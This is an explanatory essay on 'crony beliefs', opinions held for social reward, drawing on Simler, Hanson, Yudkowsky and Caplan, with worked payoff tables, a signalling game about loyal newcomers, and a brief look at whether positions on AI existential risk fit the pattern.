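# Crony beliefs: beliefs held for social reward, and whether positions on AI risk are among them

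## What it means for a belief to predict nothing

A crony belief is a belief that a person keeps mainly because others reward them for holding it. Kevin Simler coined the term in his 2016 essay *Crony Beliefs* and contrasted it with a merit belief, which a person keeps mainly because it guides action well. The economist Robin Hanson had already compared beliefs with clothes in *Are Beliefs Like Clothes?* (1997), since clothes both keep out the cold and display the wearer's allegiances. Neither man claims that a belief is false because it brings social rewards. On Simler's definition, a crony belief may be true and a merit belief may be false.

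We don't need social rewards to explain why people believe that fire burns. Simler and Hanson are concerned with opinions that have little practical use in their holder's life, and to identify them, we need a way to tell what practical use a belief has.

### Anticipated experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), proposed a test in his July 2007 blog post *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*. A person who holds a belief should be able to name an anticipated experience, meaning something they expect to observe if the belief is true and would not expect if it were false.

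His example of a belief that passes involves someone who stands beside a clock on the roof of a tall building, drops a bowling ball, and predicts when the crash will come. The prediction rests on the beliefs that gravity accelerates falling things at 9.8 metres per second per second and that the building is about 120 metres tall. A falling body covers a height *h* in a time *t* given by *h* = ½*gt*², so *t* is the square root of 240/9.8, or just under five seconds. If the second hand pointed at the 12 when the ball left the roof, it will point at about the 1 when the crash comes. Neither belief is itself a sight or a sound, but together they predict what the person will see and hear, and that prediction can be wrong. Someone who thinks the building is 200 metres tall will expect the crash after about 6.4 seconds, and watching the clock will show which prediction is closer.

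In Yudkowsky's example of a belief that predicts nothing, an English professor teaches that an invented novelist, Wulky Wilkinsen, is a "retropositional" author because his books show "alienated resublimation". When asked what resublimation is, the professor can say only that it is typical of retropositional writers. The student can now use each claim to support the other, but she can't use either to predict what she will find in the novels. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating". People can also disagree without expecting different observations. Two people who argue over whether a tree makes a sound when it falls with nobody near would expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up the same thing. They disagree only about the meaning of the word "sound".

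Passing the test does not make a belief true. A parent who sincerely expects prayer to cure a sick baby anticipates a specific experience, but may be wrong. The test also allows beliefs about things nobody can see, such as atoms, as long as something visible follows from them. It excludes explanations that people fit to events only afterwards. Believers in phlogiston, the substance that supposedly caused fire, could explain any fire once it was burning but could predict nothing about the next one. Yudkowsky therefore recommends asking which observations a belief would rule out, because a belief compatible with every possible observation gives its holder no information about what to expect.

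### Professing, cheering and belief as attire

People make many statements that fail this test, and they evidently get something out of making them. Yudkowsky offered several names for what they are doing in posts over the following weeks.

Professing is saying a sentence because the occasion calls for it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that scholars should study much of what is called religious belief as "religious profession". In *Professing and Cheering*, Yudkowsky returns to the literature students and imagines an alien anthropologist observing them. The anthropologist might do better to ask why they all write a strange sentence on their quizzes than why they all believe it, since a student can know when to write the sentence without attaching any meaning to it. Yudkowsky thinks Dennett is slightly too cynical, because most people are honest enough to feel obliged to say in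 their heads what they have said aloud.

Stating a belief can also be a form of cheering. Yudkowsky describes a panel on science and religion at which a pagan speaker spent probably five minutes reciting a creation story in which a giant primordial cow licks a god into existence. She clearly knew enough science to find the story absurd. She made no effort to persuade the audience, did not seem to be reassuring herself, and spoke with flaunting pride. He concluded that she was doing what a football fan does with a "Go Blues" banner, and nobody asks whether the banner is accurate. He thinks the absurdity even helped, because a more plausible story would have made a weaker display. This is his interpretation of one stranger, whom he does not report having asked, so it illustrates this kind of cheering better than it shows how common it is.

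The third name, belief as attire, is for a belief that serves as a mark of belonging. Yudkowsky credits the metaphor to Hanson, who was thinking of distinctive dress such as a priest's vestments. The main example in *Belief as Attire* is how Americans talked about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Yudkowsky argues that the hijackers must have seen themselves as heroes, but an American who said so in a bar in Alabama would sound like a friend of the enemy. Americans were expected to call the attacks cowardly. Belief as attire also explains the passion behind such beliefs better than professing does. Someone who merely recites a creed has to work up the feeling, but people identify easily and intensely with a team or a tribe, and they repeat what the group says with that same intensity. Yudkowsky offers this explanation as an impression and says that he is no expert.

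One reader who commented on *Belief as Attire* defended "cowardly" as a literal description because the hijackers had killed their opponents when they could have tried to persuade them. Another thought that most people who use the word mean that the hijackers attacked people who were not expected to fight back. Others disputed the label. One speaker may call the hijackers cowardly to show loyalty to a group, while another may have thought about the word and mean it. Both say the same sentence, so nobody can sort beliefs into attire and judgement by reading a list of them.

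### No consequences, no check, no cost

Three situations are easy to confuse because in each a person can keep a belief indefinitely without suffering for it.

(a) *The claim has no observable consequences.* Wilkinsen's retropositionality is one example. Another is a parable by the astronomer Carl Sagan, which Yudkowsky retells in *Belief in Belief*. A man says that there is a dragon in his garage. When visitors ask to see it, he says it is invisible. When they offer to listen for its breathing, he says it is inaudible, and when they offer to throw flour in the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it. His claim started with many observable consequences, and he withdrew them one at a time. Yudkowsky argues that the man must already expect an ordinary garage, because he knows in advance which excuses he will need. He has what Dennett calls belief in belief. He thinks, or feels,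 that he ought to believe in the dragon, and he flinches from admitting that he does not.

(b) *The claim has consequences, but its holder never checks them.* In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan gives the example of a man who thinks he can outrun a cheetah. The belief makes a definite prediction, and a race would refute it in seconds, but he will almost certainly never meet a cheetah, so the mistake is unlikely to hurt him. Beliefs about the past are often similar. Somebody who thinks that the American Civil War came before the American Revolution could find the mistake in any library, but the order of the wars makes no difference to what that person should do.

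(c) *Events show whether the belief is true, but the holder loses nothing by being wrong.* A fan who is sure that the local team will win the league finds out by the end of the season. Unless he has bet on it, he loses nothing if he is wrong, and Hanson notes that in the meantime the belief has helped him associate himself with his town. In Caplan's cases, a mistaken belief may do great damage, but nearly all of it falls on strangers.

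Caplan applies this to voting in an encyclopaedia entry on what he calls rational irrationality, published with *Economists Versus the Public on Economic Policy*. Suppose protection against imports would cost each voter $1,000, and each voter gets $10 worth of satisfaction from believing that protection is good for the economy. The belief costs a voter money only if their own vote decides the election. If the probability of that is *p*, the voter is better off with the false belief whenever −1000*p* + 10 > 0, that is, whenever *p* is below 1%. In a large election *p* is far lower. At one in a million, the belief's expected cost to its holder is a tenth of a cent. Since every voter is in this position, they all believe in protection and vote for it, and each ends up $990 worse off. Caplan compares them to a surgeon who would like to think that he operates well when drunk. The surgeon refrains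 because lawsuits would ruin him, but he reasons just as badly about economics when he votes.

The sums are invented to show the mechanism. The model also requires voters to sense, at some level, that their votes hardly count, yet so many of them vote, which is a little awkward for Caplan. Elections are a less clear example of (c) than football. A trade policy does have effects, but they are mixed with everything else that happens to an economy, and few voters go back to look. Much political opinion therefore lies somewhere between (b) and (c).

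Whether a belief's accuracy matters to the person who holds it depends on the person as well as the claim. A history professor who confused the two wars could lose his reputation. Simler says that most people can take no action on climate change whose benefit to them depends on whether their opinion of it is right, but he makes exceptions for insurers and for someone on the Florida coast who moves inland to escape floods.

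The theory of social reward mostly concerns (b) and (c). Hanson expects the practical role of beliefs to dominate where other people take little interest and mistakes hurt the person who makes them, as in engineering projects and military missions. He expects the social role to dominate where others take a keen interest and mistakes do little harm to the person who makes them. These conditions describe the believer's incentives, and a claim that meets them may still be easy to test. People are also rewarded for claims of type (a), as when the student gets marks for repeating the word "retropositional", but she didn't give up a better forecast of the novels to get them. We can say that reward has pulled a belief away from the evidence only if there is evidence about the claim, and there can be such evidence only if the claim has consequences.

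The absence of a penalty for error does not show that people hold a belief for social reward. Almost everyone who has an opinion on the order of the two American wars has the right one, although most of them would face no penalty for getting it wrong. Caplan observes that such errors can hurt a person only through other people's reactions, and that "the danger is deviance, not error", since someone who scoffs at bizarre views of history loses standing among people who hold them. This gives people a motive to agree with their neighbours, whether or not the neighbours are right.

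### Why hold such beliefs firmly?

*The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), a post on a Cardiff University blog, starts from the philosopher Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as the maps by which we steer. If beliefs guide our actions, it is odd that so many people's beliefs are so badly wrong. Cases (b) and (c) partly explain the errors, since a belief that nobody acts on can stay wrong for a lifetime. But they don't explain why people are so attached to these beliefs. One would expect people to hold an opinion of no practical use loosely, seldom mention it, and drop it without regret when somebody offered a better one.

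People do welcome correction about many things that matter to them. Simler imagines being grateful to a neighbour who tells him that his daughter's football match starts at five, not at six as he had thought. But on politics and religion, where he will probably never act on the answer, he would expect himself and others to be proud of their opinions and angry when challenged. He repeats a story about an economist at a picnic whose companions edged away from him along the blanket when he argued that minimum wage laws can do harm.

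Caplan finds the same pattern puzzling as a matter of economics. Under the standard theory, rational ignorance, people sensibly do without information that takes time to get and brings them no benefit. But people who know how little they have looked into a question ought to be open-minded about it. In politics, Caplan instead sees passionate protectionists who can rarely explain comparative advantage, the standard economic case for trade, and people who treat new evidence as a threat. He bases this on general observation and gives no figures. His explanation is only partly social, because some beliefs would be comforting or flattering even to someone alone on a desert island.

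There are three competing explanations for this firmness. The first is social reward, where people hold and defend the belief because their standing with others depends on it. The second is deference, where people sincerely adopt the belief from a source they judge more competent or trustworthy than themselves, and their certainty reflects their trust in that source. The third is insincere report, where some people who announce the belief do not hold it, as the philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Believing in Shmeliefs* about some of the stranger things people say they believe. The three are hard to tell apart from a statement alone. Behavior may be more informative because, as Levy also points out, reported beliefs differ greatly in how much they affect what people go on to infer and do.

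Opinion about AI risk is a good test case for comparing them. The largest claim in the debate is that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, which is known as existential risk from AI. Few people who argue about it will gain or lose personally by having the right opinion this year, and they argue heatedly and in public. Yudkowsky is among the claim's best-known defenders, and his critics now make a complaint against him much like the one he made against the literature professor. *Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom* objects that the theory he and his co-author Nate Soares defend yields predictions about future superintelligent machines but no testable ones about the systems that come before. Even if the objection is fair, the claim does not belong in case (a), because decades of people living safely alongside machines far more capable than themselves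 would count heavily against it. But this check comes late, and if the claim is true it comes too late to be of use to anyone, which places the claim nearer to (b).

Soon after the 2007 post appeared, one reader suggested that its own audience wore some beliefs as attire. The reader's example was what people say "as Singularitarians", meaning believers in a coming transformation of the world by machine intelligence, when they repeat the standard position without having thought it through. The reader added that it is not always easy to tell when people are doing this.

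## The crony belief account of Hanson and Simler

The reader who suspected Singularitarians of wearing their opinions like clothes was using a comparison Hanson had developed ten years earlier. Hanson noted that clothes keep people warm and dry and protect them from injury. Because others can see them, clothes also show which groups the wearer belongs to, how rich he is and how independent he would like to appear. People in milder climates have more freedom to dress for show.

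Beliefs also serve two purposes. They inform their holder's choices, and other people notice them and react. Someone who is optimistic about his future may find it easier to attract a partner. Someone who believes that UFOs are alien craft can pass for an independent thinker, while someone who dismisses them can pass for scientifically educated. Two people can therefore benefit from giving opposite answers to the same question to different audiences, and the benefit doesn't show which of them is right.

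In Hanson's version of a mild climate, mistakes do the holder of a belief little harm, and other people care what the holder thinks. In a later book chapter from 2009, which *Belief Signaling* quotes, he wrote only that we mainly care about the image a belief projects when the belief has few direct personal consequences. This shorter version leaves out the condition that other people care, and the omission matters for Simler's argument about climate change.

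The two jobs conflict only because people can't easily separate what they say from what they think. Hanson remarks that bikinis might be in fashion in the Arctic if residents could hide a parka underneath. Likewise, people who could easily profess one thing and think another could always keep their private opinions as accurate as possible. He assumes this is usually hard, so people who want the social benefits of a belief tend to end up holding it.

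### The mayor's nephew

In *Crony Beliefs*, Simler compares beliefs to employees. A brain "hires" beliefs to inform it about the world, and it should fire those that do the job badly. He then imagines Acme, a property developer in a town called Nepotsville, where companies that hire the city council's friends and relatives get their permits and contracts, while companies that refuse face lawsuits and smears in the local papers. Acme hires the mayor's nephew, Robert, as a business analyst. Robert is unqualified, but the company profits from employing him because the mayor leaves it alone.

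A visitor who met Robert six months later might not notice anything odd, since he attends meetings and makes spreadsheets like everybody else. The visitor would learn more by watching Robert's colleagues. His boss tolerates his mistakes and works overtime to make up for them, and nobody considers firing him. Simler thinks we should look for crony beliefs in the same way, by watching how people treat a belief when somebody challenges it. He lists several signs, and the most important is strong emotion.

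People can also take up beliefs as a way of influencing others, which Simler calls posturing. He describes six ways of doing it:

- *Blending in* means holding ordinary opinions to avoid attention.
- *Sticking out* means holding unorthodox ones to show independence, which he suspects is a main motive for believing conspiracy theories.
- *Sucking up* covers flattery of the powerful and loyalty to one's own people, as when a parent insists that her son would never do such a thing.
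- *Showing off* means using a belief to display intelligence, kindness or some other quality.
- *Cheerleading* means believing what one wants others to believe, as an overconfident founder does.
- *Jockeying for high ground* means claiming moral or social superiority, for instance by thinking that New York has much more culture than San Francisco.

The first two call for opposite behaviour, so together they could explain almost any opinion, popular or unpopular. Simler acknowledges this difficulty, noting that a person has many audiences and that a belief that pleases one may annoy another. He concludes that an outsider can never be certain why somebody adopted a given belief.

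He also warns against treating the two kinds of belief as exclusive. Someone who thinks her team at work is capable uses that belief to decide whether to stay, and her colleagues trust her more for expressing it. Simler therefore rates beliefs on two dimensions, pragmatic value and social value. He calls a belief a "merit belief" when its pragmatic value is far greater, and a "crony belief" when its social value is far greater. A crony belief can be true, just as Robert, the mayor's nephew, could be a good analyst. Merit beliefs can be false for reasons that have nothing to do with other people. Someone who hears a noise in the woods does well to assume it is an animal, although it is usually the wind, because mistaking an animal for the wind is far more dangerous than the reverse.

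### The payoff of a belief

Neither man writes the theory as a formula, but its core fits on one line:

payoff of a belief = (stakes × gain in accuracy) + social reward

The stakes are what the holder personally gains by acting on the right answer instead of the wrong one. The gain in accuracy is how much more likely the holder is to be right with this belief than with what they would otherwise believe. The social reward is what other people's reactions are worth to the holder, and it can be negative. The product in brackets corresponds to Simler's pragmatic value.

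The two terms can differ greatly, as an invented example shows. A voter in an American presidential election must form an opinion on two policies, one of which would leave her $10,000 better off than the other. Her friends all favour the same policy, and agreeing with them is worth $20 to her. If she agrees with them, she has an even chance of being right. If she studied the question, her chance would rise to 90%. In their later book, Simler and Hanson put the probability that one vote decides such an election at about 1 in 60 million, according to an unsigned digest in *Book Summaries*. Her stakes are therefore $10,000 divided by 60 million, or about a sixtieth of a cent.

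| Who is forming the opinion | Stakes | Stakes × 0.4 | Reward for agreeing with friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voter, counting only her own gain | $0.00017 | $0.00007 | $20 |
| The same woman as an importer, with $10,000 riding on the answer | $10,000 | $4,000 | $20 |
| The voter, if the right policy is worth $100 to each of 300 million people and she values a stranger's dollar at one cent | $5 | $2 | $20 |
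| The voter, if she values a stranger's dollar as much as her own | $500 | $200 | $20 |

In the first row the social reward is about 300,000 times as large as the reward for accuracy. In the second row the same woman has the same friends, but she would be foolish to listen to them. The last two rows show how much the result depends on the voter's selfishness. A voter who cared about everyone equally would multiply the tiny probability of casting the deciding vote by an enormous total benefit, and so would have good reason to get the answer right. The claim that voters have nothing at stake holds only if they care very little about strangers or never do this calculation.

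### Caplan's rational irrationality

The formula omits the private pleasure of holding a belief, and this is where Caplan's theory differs most from Simler's. For Caplan, people have preferences over beliefs just as they do over food. A nationalist enjoys thinking that foreign goods are overpriced junk, but the more he loses by acting on that belief, the less he indulges in it. In an election he loses almost nothing by acting on it, so Caplan compares voters to diners at an all-you-can-eat buffet, who eat until they can't face another bite.

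In Caplan's description, people believe whatever feels best, but keep a half-conscious lookout for questions on which an error would hurt them and think harder when one comes up. They don't have to discover the truth and then reject it. His economics students get angry when he tells them that pushing up wages causes unemployment, but none of them asks for a million dollars a year on a job application.

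Caplan's most striking example is Stalin. Marxist philosophers objected to both modern genetics and modern physics. Stalin backed Trofim Lysenko, a quack who rejected genetics, and thousands of geneticists and plant biologists lost their posts. A conference that would have begun a similar purge in physics was cancelled, and the historian Caplan follows thinks the order must have come from Stalin. Beria, who ran the atomic project, had asked its chief scientist whether relativity and quantum mechanics were contrary to materialism. The scientist answered that if the Soviet Union rejected those theories, it would have to give up the bomb too. Stalin wanted the bomb badly, but he had shown that he could tolerate famine. The case fits the first term of the formula, although Caplan admits that Stalin may have privately scoffed at the doctrine all along, in which case his beliefs never changed.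 Caplan finds that less plausible, and he offers his cases as illustrations, not proof.

Simler and Caplan disagree about what people would believe without an audience. Simler imagines *Solo sapiens*, a species as intelligent as we are but with no social life. He supposes its members would make only small, random, correctable mistakes, though he admits he has little confidence in this. Caplan thinks a person alone on a desert island would still have comforting illusions. Readers of Simler's essay raised the same objection, suggesting that a man alone might well tell himself a climb was less risky than it was. As the digest summarizes it, Simler and Hanson's book answers with an evolutionary argument that raising one's self-esteem by self-deception is like warming a thermostat with a hair dryer, which raises the reading but leaves the house cold.

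Caplan quotes former communists on the agony of losing their faith, but they also lost their comrades, so we can't tell from their testimony whether they missed the comfort of the belief or the company. His better example is the mathematician John Nash, who believed during his schizophrenia that he was a godlike, messianic figure and experienced recovery as a loss. It is hard to see how that belief won him allies. One man's psychosis is weak evidence about ordinary beliefs, but it suggests that beliefs can have a private appeal that Simler's theory leaves out.

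The economist Tyler Cowen raised a different problem with Caplan, which Hanson quotes in *Myth of the Rational Academic* on Overcoming Bias. Many people believe in astrology, but few demand that their leaders consult the stars. If voters lose nothing by holding false political beliefs, why don't they go further? Social reward may explain this, since a voter who made that demand would embarrass himself in front of his friends.

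Besides high turnout, Caplan has to explain why people don't vote for minor parties more often, as they presumably would if they sensed how little their votes count. In support of his view, he points to the poll taxes that some places once charged, which cut turnout considerably. He infers that people who say every vote matters don't think so when they have to pay. But the drop in turnout fits just as well with voters who care a little about strangers, as in the third row of the table.

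### Politics and religion in *The Elephant in the Brain*

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), Simler and Hanson argue that people hide selfish motives from others and from themselves. According to *Book Summaries*, they contrast two imaginary citizens in their discussion of politics. The Do-Right votes to improve the country, while the apparatchik, named after Soviet officials, wants to show loyalty to a side. A Do-Right would try hardest to vote where the result was in doubt, and in a safe state might volunteer at an after-school programme on election day instead. Yet turnout in swing states is only 1 to 4 percentage points higher than elsewhere.

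This is evidence about why people vote, not why they believe what they do. A sense of civic duty would also lead people to vote in safe states. Hanson and Simler add that parents of children in state schools are no keener on school funding than childless people, and that young men liable to the draft have been no more opposed to military escalation than older men. These findings are evidence against self-interested voting, but they don't show whether voters are apparatchiks or Do-Rights. Caplan reads similar evidence as showing that voters sincerely want what is best for society but are mistaken about what that is.

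The book also reports that people often answer the same policy question differently a few months later, apparently because they make up an answer each time. Simler and Hanson take this to show that the opinions aren't guiding anyone's actions. Loyalty doesn't easily explain the changes either, since a loyal partisan should keep to the same line. The formula suggests that people have little reason to settle on a view about a technical question that no friend ever raises, because both terms are close to zero. Many people do care about party membership itself. In a 2010 survey, 49% of Republicans and 33% of Democrats said they would be upset if their child married someone from the other party.

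Hanson and Simler argue that people worship, and hold religious beliefs, mainly because it helps them socially. They explain belief in a god who punishes wrongdoing by noting that people who fear divine punishment behave better, so everyone gains by convincing others that they believe, and the best way to do that is to believe. As evidence that doctrine is secondary, they point to people who behave in similar ways without any supernatural belief, such as American schoolchildren pledging allegiance to the flag and North Koreans revering their leader.

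Caplan, who admired the book, criticised this chapter on Econlib (2018). He sees no logic in the comparison with secular movements, because the similarities don't show that religion's distinctive features are unimportant. He is right. The parallels show that people can behave devoutly without believing in gods, but religious people's beliefs may still influence how they behave. He also thinks that doctrine plainly drove the Protestant Reformation, whatever the underlying politics. And Luther and Calvin taught that people cannot affect their own salvation, yet fundamentalist Protestants have long been known for following rules strictly, which one would not expect if fear of punishment produced good behaviour.

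One reader of Caplan's post replied that people differ in how much the content of a belief moves them, and that founders of movements, such as Luther and Calvin, are at one extreme. That seems a sensible reading of both sides. If so, the same creed could be a merit belief for its founder, or at least a conviction he acts on, and a crony belief for many of his followers.

*Book Review*, a long and mostly favourable review, makes a more general objection. Hanson tends to reason that if people cared only about an official goal, such as health or good policy, they would pursue it far more efficiently than they do, so they must want something else instead. The review argues that they want something else as well, and that they must make some real progress towards the official goal or others will notice that they don't care about it. Simler's two dimensions already allow for this, but slogans of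 the form "politics isn't about policy" obscure it.

### Why believe when one could lie

Simler draws on the biologist Robert Trivers to explain why people believe what they are rewarded for saying, when they could apparently do better by knowing the truth and lying: "We deceive ourselves the better to deceive others." Other people are good at catching liars, but a speaker who believes what he says has no inconsistency to hide and doesn't need to remember which story he told to whom.

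This advantage carries a risk, because a sincere believer may act on the false belief. Whether the advantage outweighs the risk depends on the case. Melting Asphalt's *Evidence for epistemic cronyism*, an appendix to the essay, gives four factors that affect the balance.

The first factor is how complicated the deception is and how long it must last. A lie is enough for a small, single occasion, but someone who has to keep up an elaborate story for years, in front of several audiences, will find it easier to believe it. The second is scrutiny. Listeners can catch a liar in a contradiction, but they can hardly catch out someone who sincerely holds a convenient opinion, so Simler expects people to believe their most important fictions. The third favours lying, because a belief that conflicts with much else the person thinks takes a lot of work to maintain and makes him sound insincere even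 when he isn't.

The fourth factor is how dangerous it would be to act on the belief. Simler's example of a safe belief is that chief executives earn too much, since most people who believe it can't do anything about it. By contrast, someone with a treacherous colleague may need to smile at him but would be unwise to believe he is a friend. This factor is the stakes term of the formula again. People who want the social reward will lie for it when the stakes are high and will tend to believe when they are low.

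Simler and Hanson's book adds a case in which a lie would not work at all. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who pulls off his steering wheel and waves it at his opponent will win if the opponent believes he can't steer. Similarly, a person known for fanatical conviction may get concessions that a calculating person would not.

It is harder to establish that minds work like this. The book's evidence includes experiments on patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Researchers showed one patient's right hemisphere a picture of snow, and his left hand, which that hemisphere controls, pointed to a shovel. His left hemisphere, which controls speech, had seen only something to do with chickens, and he explained that shovels are for cleaning out the chicken coop. People can evidently invent explanations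 and believe them, but the patient had nobody to impress, so the experiment doesn't show that they do this for social advantage. Simler's appendix also cites the many biases psychologists have found in how people handle evidence. Biases that flatter the person fit his theory best, but they fit Caplan's comforting illusions equally well.

Simler concedes that people readily ignore a crony belief when acting on it would be inconvenient. The book gives the similar example of a believer in Heaven who still fears death, and explains that different systems in the brain can hold inconsistent information. This helps to explain how self-deception could be safe, but it weakens Hanson's starting premise, because a person who sincerely professes one thing while acting on accurate information gets both the social benefit of the belief and the practical benefit of accuracy. It also raises a doubt about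 the word "belief". In a note to his essay, Simler defines beliefs as representations that we treat as though they were true. An opinion that its holder abandons whenever it gets in the way hardly meets that definition, which makes Levy's suggestion that some reported beliefs are not beliefs at all more attractive.

### The case of climate change

Late in *Crony Beliefs*, Simler accuses his reader of holding a crony belief about climate change, whether the reader accepts the scientific consensus or thinks it a hoax. He exempts only the radically uncertain. He argues that since hardly anyone can profit from being right about the climate, people's incentives must come entirely from how others judge them, which makes the belief a crony. The reader can't rebut this by pointing to evidence, careful reasoning or sincerity, he says, because Simler hasn't called the belief false. He makes the same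 charge against most political, religious and ethical opinions, and even against "I'm a good person".

One reader replied that anybody can bet on future global temperatures, so some actions do have payoffs that depend on beliefs about the climate. This is a weak objection, since hardly anyone places such bets. The same reader's other example, Jupiter's Great Red Spot, is a stronger one. Astronomers say that the spot is a persistent storm, and it is even harder to think of an action whose payoff depends on believing this. By Simler's reasoning, this should be a crony belief of the purest kind, but nobody thinks that it is.

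In the formula, the stakes are nil for the Great Red Spot and close to nil for the climate. The social reward is also close to nil for the Great Red Spot, because no one's friends care about it. People believe that it is a storm because a book or a teacher told them so. Climate opinion is a plausible candidate for a crony belief because it divides political parties, so people win and lose friends over it. Low stakes leave room for a social cause, but showing that there is one requires evidence about the rewards and whether they changed anyone's mind. Hanson's 1997 essay included the condition that Simler needed, which is that other people take an interest in the belief.

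A belief can bring a large social reward without being held for that reward. Imagine a retired engineer who has read widely on the climate and would hold the same view among people who ridiculed it. Her friends happen to agree with her and think well of her for it. On Simler's definition her belief is a crony, because its social value far exceeds its practical value to her. But in his analogy, Acme hired Robert *because* of the mayor. If Robert had been the best applicant and Acme had wanted him anyway, few people would call it cronyism. If "crony" describes only the rewards a belief brings, Simler's accusation is plausible for many people but is only a weak criticism of them. If it describes why they hold the belief, the accusation is serious, but he hasn't shown that it is true. The engineer's evidence and reasoning would be a good reply to that more serious accusation.

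Simler advises extreme humility about specific beliefs and recommends sticking to generalisations. In the essay's appendix, he calls it nearly impossible to prove that any particular belief is a crony. He and Hanson advise readers of their later book not to apply this kind of explanation to the person in front of them.

### Remedies

The usual advice to people with inaccurate beliefs is to learn critical thinking. Simler thinks this treats only the symptom if nothing else changes. Suppose a well-meaning executive at Acme, who doesn't know about the mayor, notices that Robert and others like him do poor work and introduces performance reviews. Either the company fires the cronies and the city council punishes it, or the managers who understand the situation have to work harder to protect them. Similarly, someone who learns to reason well among people who reward bad beliefs must either lose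 friends or build better defences for what those friends want to hear. In a note, Simler allows one argument for teaching individuals, which is that social pressure may have damaged their reasoning too badly for it to recover by itself.

Simler would change the social pressure on beliefs. If people judged one another only on the accuracy of their beliefs, nobody would have a social motive to believe anything false. His example is LessWrong, the web forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. He thinks its members have agreed to judge each other on accuracy, or at least on habits that tend to produce it.

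Readers objected that people can't see whether someone else's belief is accurate, only whether it resembles their own, which they take to be accurate. A community that sets out to reward truth may therefore end up rewarding agreement. One reader concluded that it is better to leave every community, and another that it is better to try several. Simler's remedy should work best where events soon settle the question, as with a forecast about next month, because members can then compare one another's beliefs with what happened.

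Hanson is less inclined to see individuals as the problem. He doesn't find it obvious that people, given what they want, put too much weight on the social role of their beliefs, so he sees no clear case for teaching them to put less on it. He compares mistaken beliefs about politics and UFOs with teenage smoking. Teenagers smoke partly to look independent and worldly, and they won't stop in large numbers until they have another way to do that. People who use political opinions to show that they care about others would also need another way to show it.

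His second proposal is to delegate certain decisions to an institution, such as a political party or an academic journal, whose members face social pressures that reward accuracy on those matters. By the time of *Robin Hanson on Signaling and Self-Deception* (2018), an interview with Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he was emphasizing the role of the audience. People push medicine on their relatives to show that they care, and since neither the relatives nor anyone watching knows which treatments work, the people pushing it don't take much trouble to find out either. If the onlookers knew more, showing care would require choosing treatments that work.

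Caplan would rather have voters decide less and markets and experts decide more, but he uses social reward when he teaches. He says that telling students he is right and they are wrong doesn't help. He does better by telling them that the people outside the room are wrong and asking whether they want to be like them.

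## How holding a belief can signal loyalty or ability

Simler and Hanson's account requires other people to reward a person's beliefs. The mayor of Nepotsville wants his nephew to have a job, but it is less obvious why a voter's friends should care what she thinks about a policy that none of them can change. One answer is that they can learn about her from her opinion. If the people who hold it tend to be loyal, clever or kind, her friends have a practical reason to treat her better for holding it. Economists and biologists developed signalling theory to explain such things as university degrees and peacocks' tails, and it describes when this can work.

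### Signals and cues

A signal is an observable trait or act that informs others about a hidden quality and exists partly because it does so. A trait that informs others only by accident is a cue. For example, listeners can infer from a foreign accent where a speaker grew up, but she didn't acquire it to inform them.

Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*, a podcast interview with the philosopher Daniel Williams, gives two examples of reliable signals from biology. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes the bird easy for predators to spot, so a peacock that survives with a large one must be strong. A lion's roar takes very little effort, but its loudness depends on the lion's size, so a small lion cannot fake a loud one. A signal can therefore be reliable even if it is easy for honest senders, as long as it is hard or unrewarding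 for dishonest ones.

Brusse, Handfield and Zollman (2022), in *Explaining costly religious practices*, state the condition more generally. Sending the signal must be worthwhile, on balance, for people who have the quality but not for people who lack it. This can happen because people who have the quality find the signal easier to send. Any job applicant can say "I will work hard", but finishing a difficult degree while working full-time is much easier for someone diligent. It can also happen because they gain more from sending it. When churchgoers put money in the collection plate in front of one another, the gift costs a committed member and a freeloader the same amount, but the favour it earns is worth more to the member, who means to spend his life in that community.

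*Estimated costs and benefits of participation in an extreme ritual in Mauritius* gives some support to this second mechanism. It reports that committed members rated the ritual's cost as high but saw greater benefits in it. Many of those benefits were supernatural, though, and someone who expects a god to reward him has a reason to take part even if nobody is watching.

### A game with loyal and disloyal newcomers

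An invented example shows how the usefulness of a belief as a signal can depend on what people must give up to hold it. Members of a commune believe that its late founder never slept. Some newcomers are loyal and will stay for life, while others will leave as soon as it suits them, and only the newcomer knows which he is. Members must decide whether to trust him with the commune's savings. They gain 5 points if they trust a loyal newcomer and lose 10 if they trust a disloyal one, so on average they gain by trusting someone only if the chance that he is loyal is above two-thirds.

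The commune's trust is worth 10 points to a loyal newcomer, who will enjoy it for decades, and 4 points to a disloyal one. If newcomers adopt the belief about the founder, their old friends will laugh at them, which hurts both types equally. The table shows what each type gets if members trust everybody who adopts the belief and nobody else. A newcomer who doesn't adopt it gets 0.

| Cost of ridicule | Loyal newcomer who adopts | Disloyal newcomer who adopts | Who adopts |
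|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 − 2 = 2 | Everyone |
| 6 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Only the loyal |
| 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 4 − 12 = −8 | Nobody |

At a cost of 6, members can trust every believer without making a mistake. Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium, because the two types behave differently and nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Any cost between 4 and 10 gives the same result.

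If a newcomer who adopts the belief loses 2 points to ridicule, the outcome depends on how many newcomers are loyal. If 80% are, everyone adopts the belief, so members learn nothing from it about who is loyal. They still gain by trusting believers, because the average newcomer is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 points to them. If they would take a refusal to believe as a sign of disloyalty, a loyal newcomer who refused would lose 8 points, so no one refuses. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which every newcomer loses 2 points to ridicule and members would choose just as well if they never asked about the founder. Brusse and colleagues note that this makes the arrangement fragile. Outrage may help to sustain it, because a member who denounces an unbeliever also reminds everyone that he believes.

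If only half the newcomers are loyal, members would lose by trusting everyone, so a belief that everyone held would earn no trust. Out of 100 newcomers, the commune may then end up with all 50 loyal ones and 25 of the disloyal ones adopting the belief, and members trusting half of the believers. Two-thirds of believers are then loyal, so members neither gain nor lose on average by trusting them. A disloyal believer has an even chance of getting 4 points and loses 2 by adopting the belief, so on average he does no better or worse than if he had refused.

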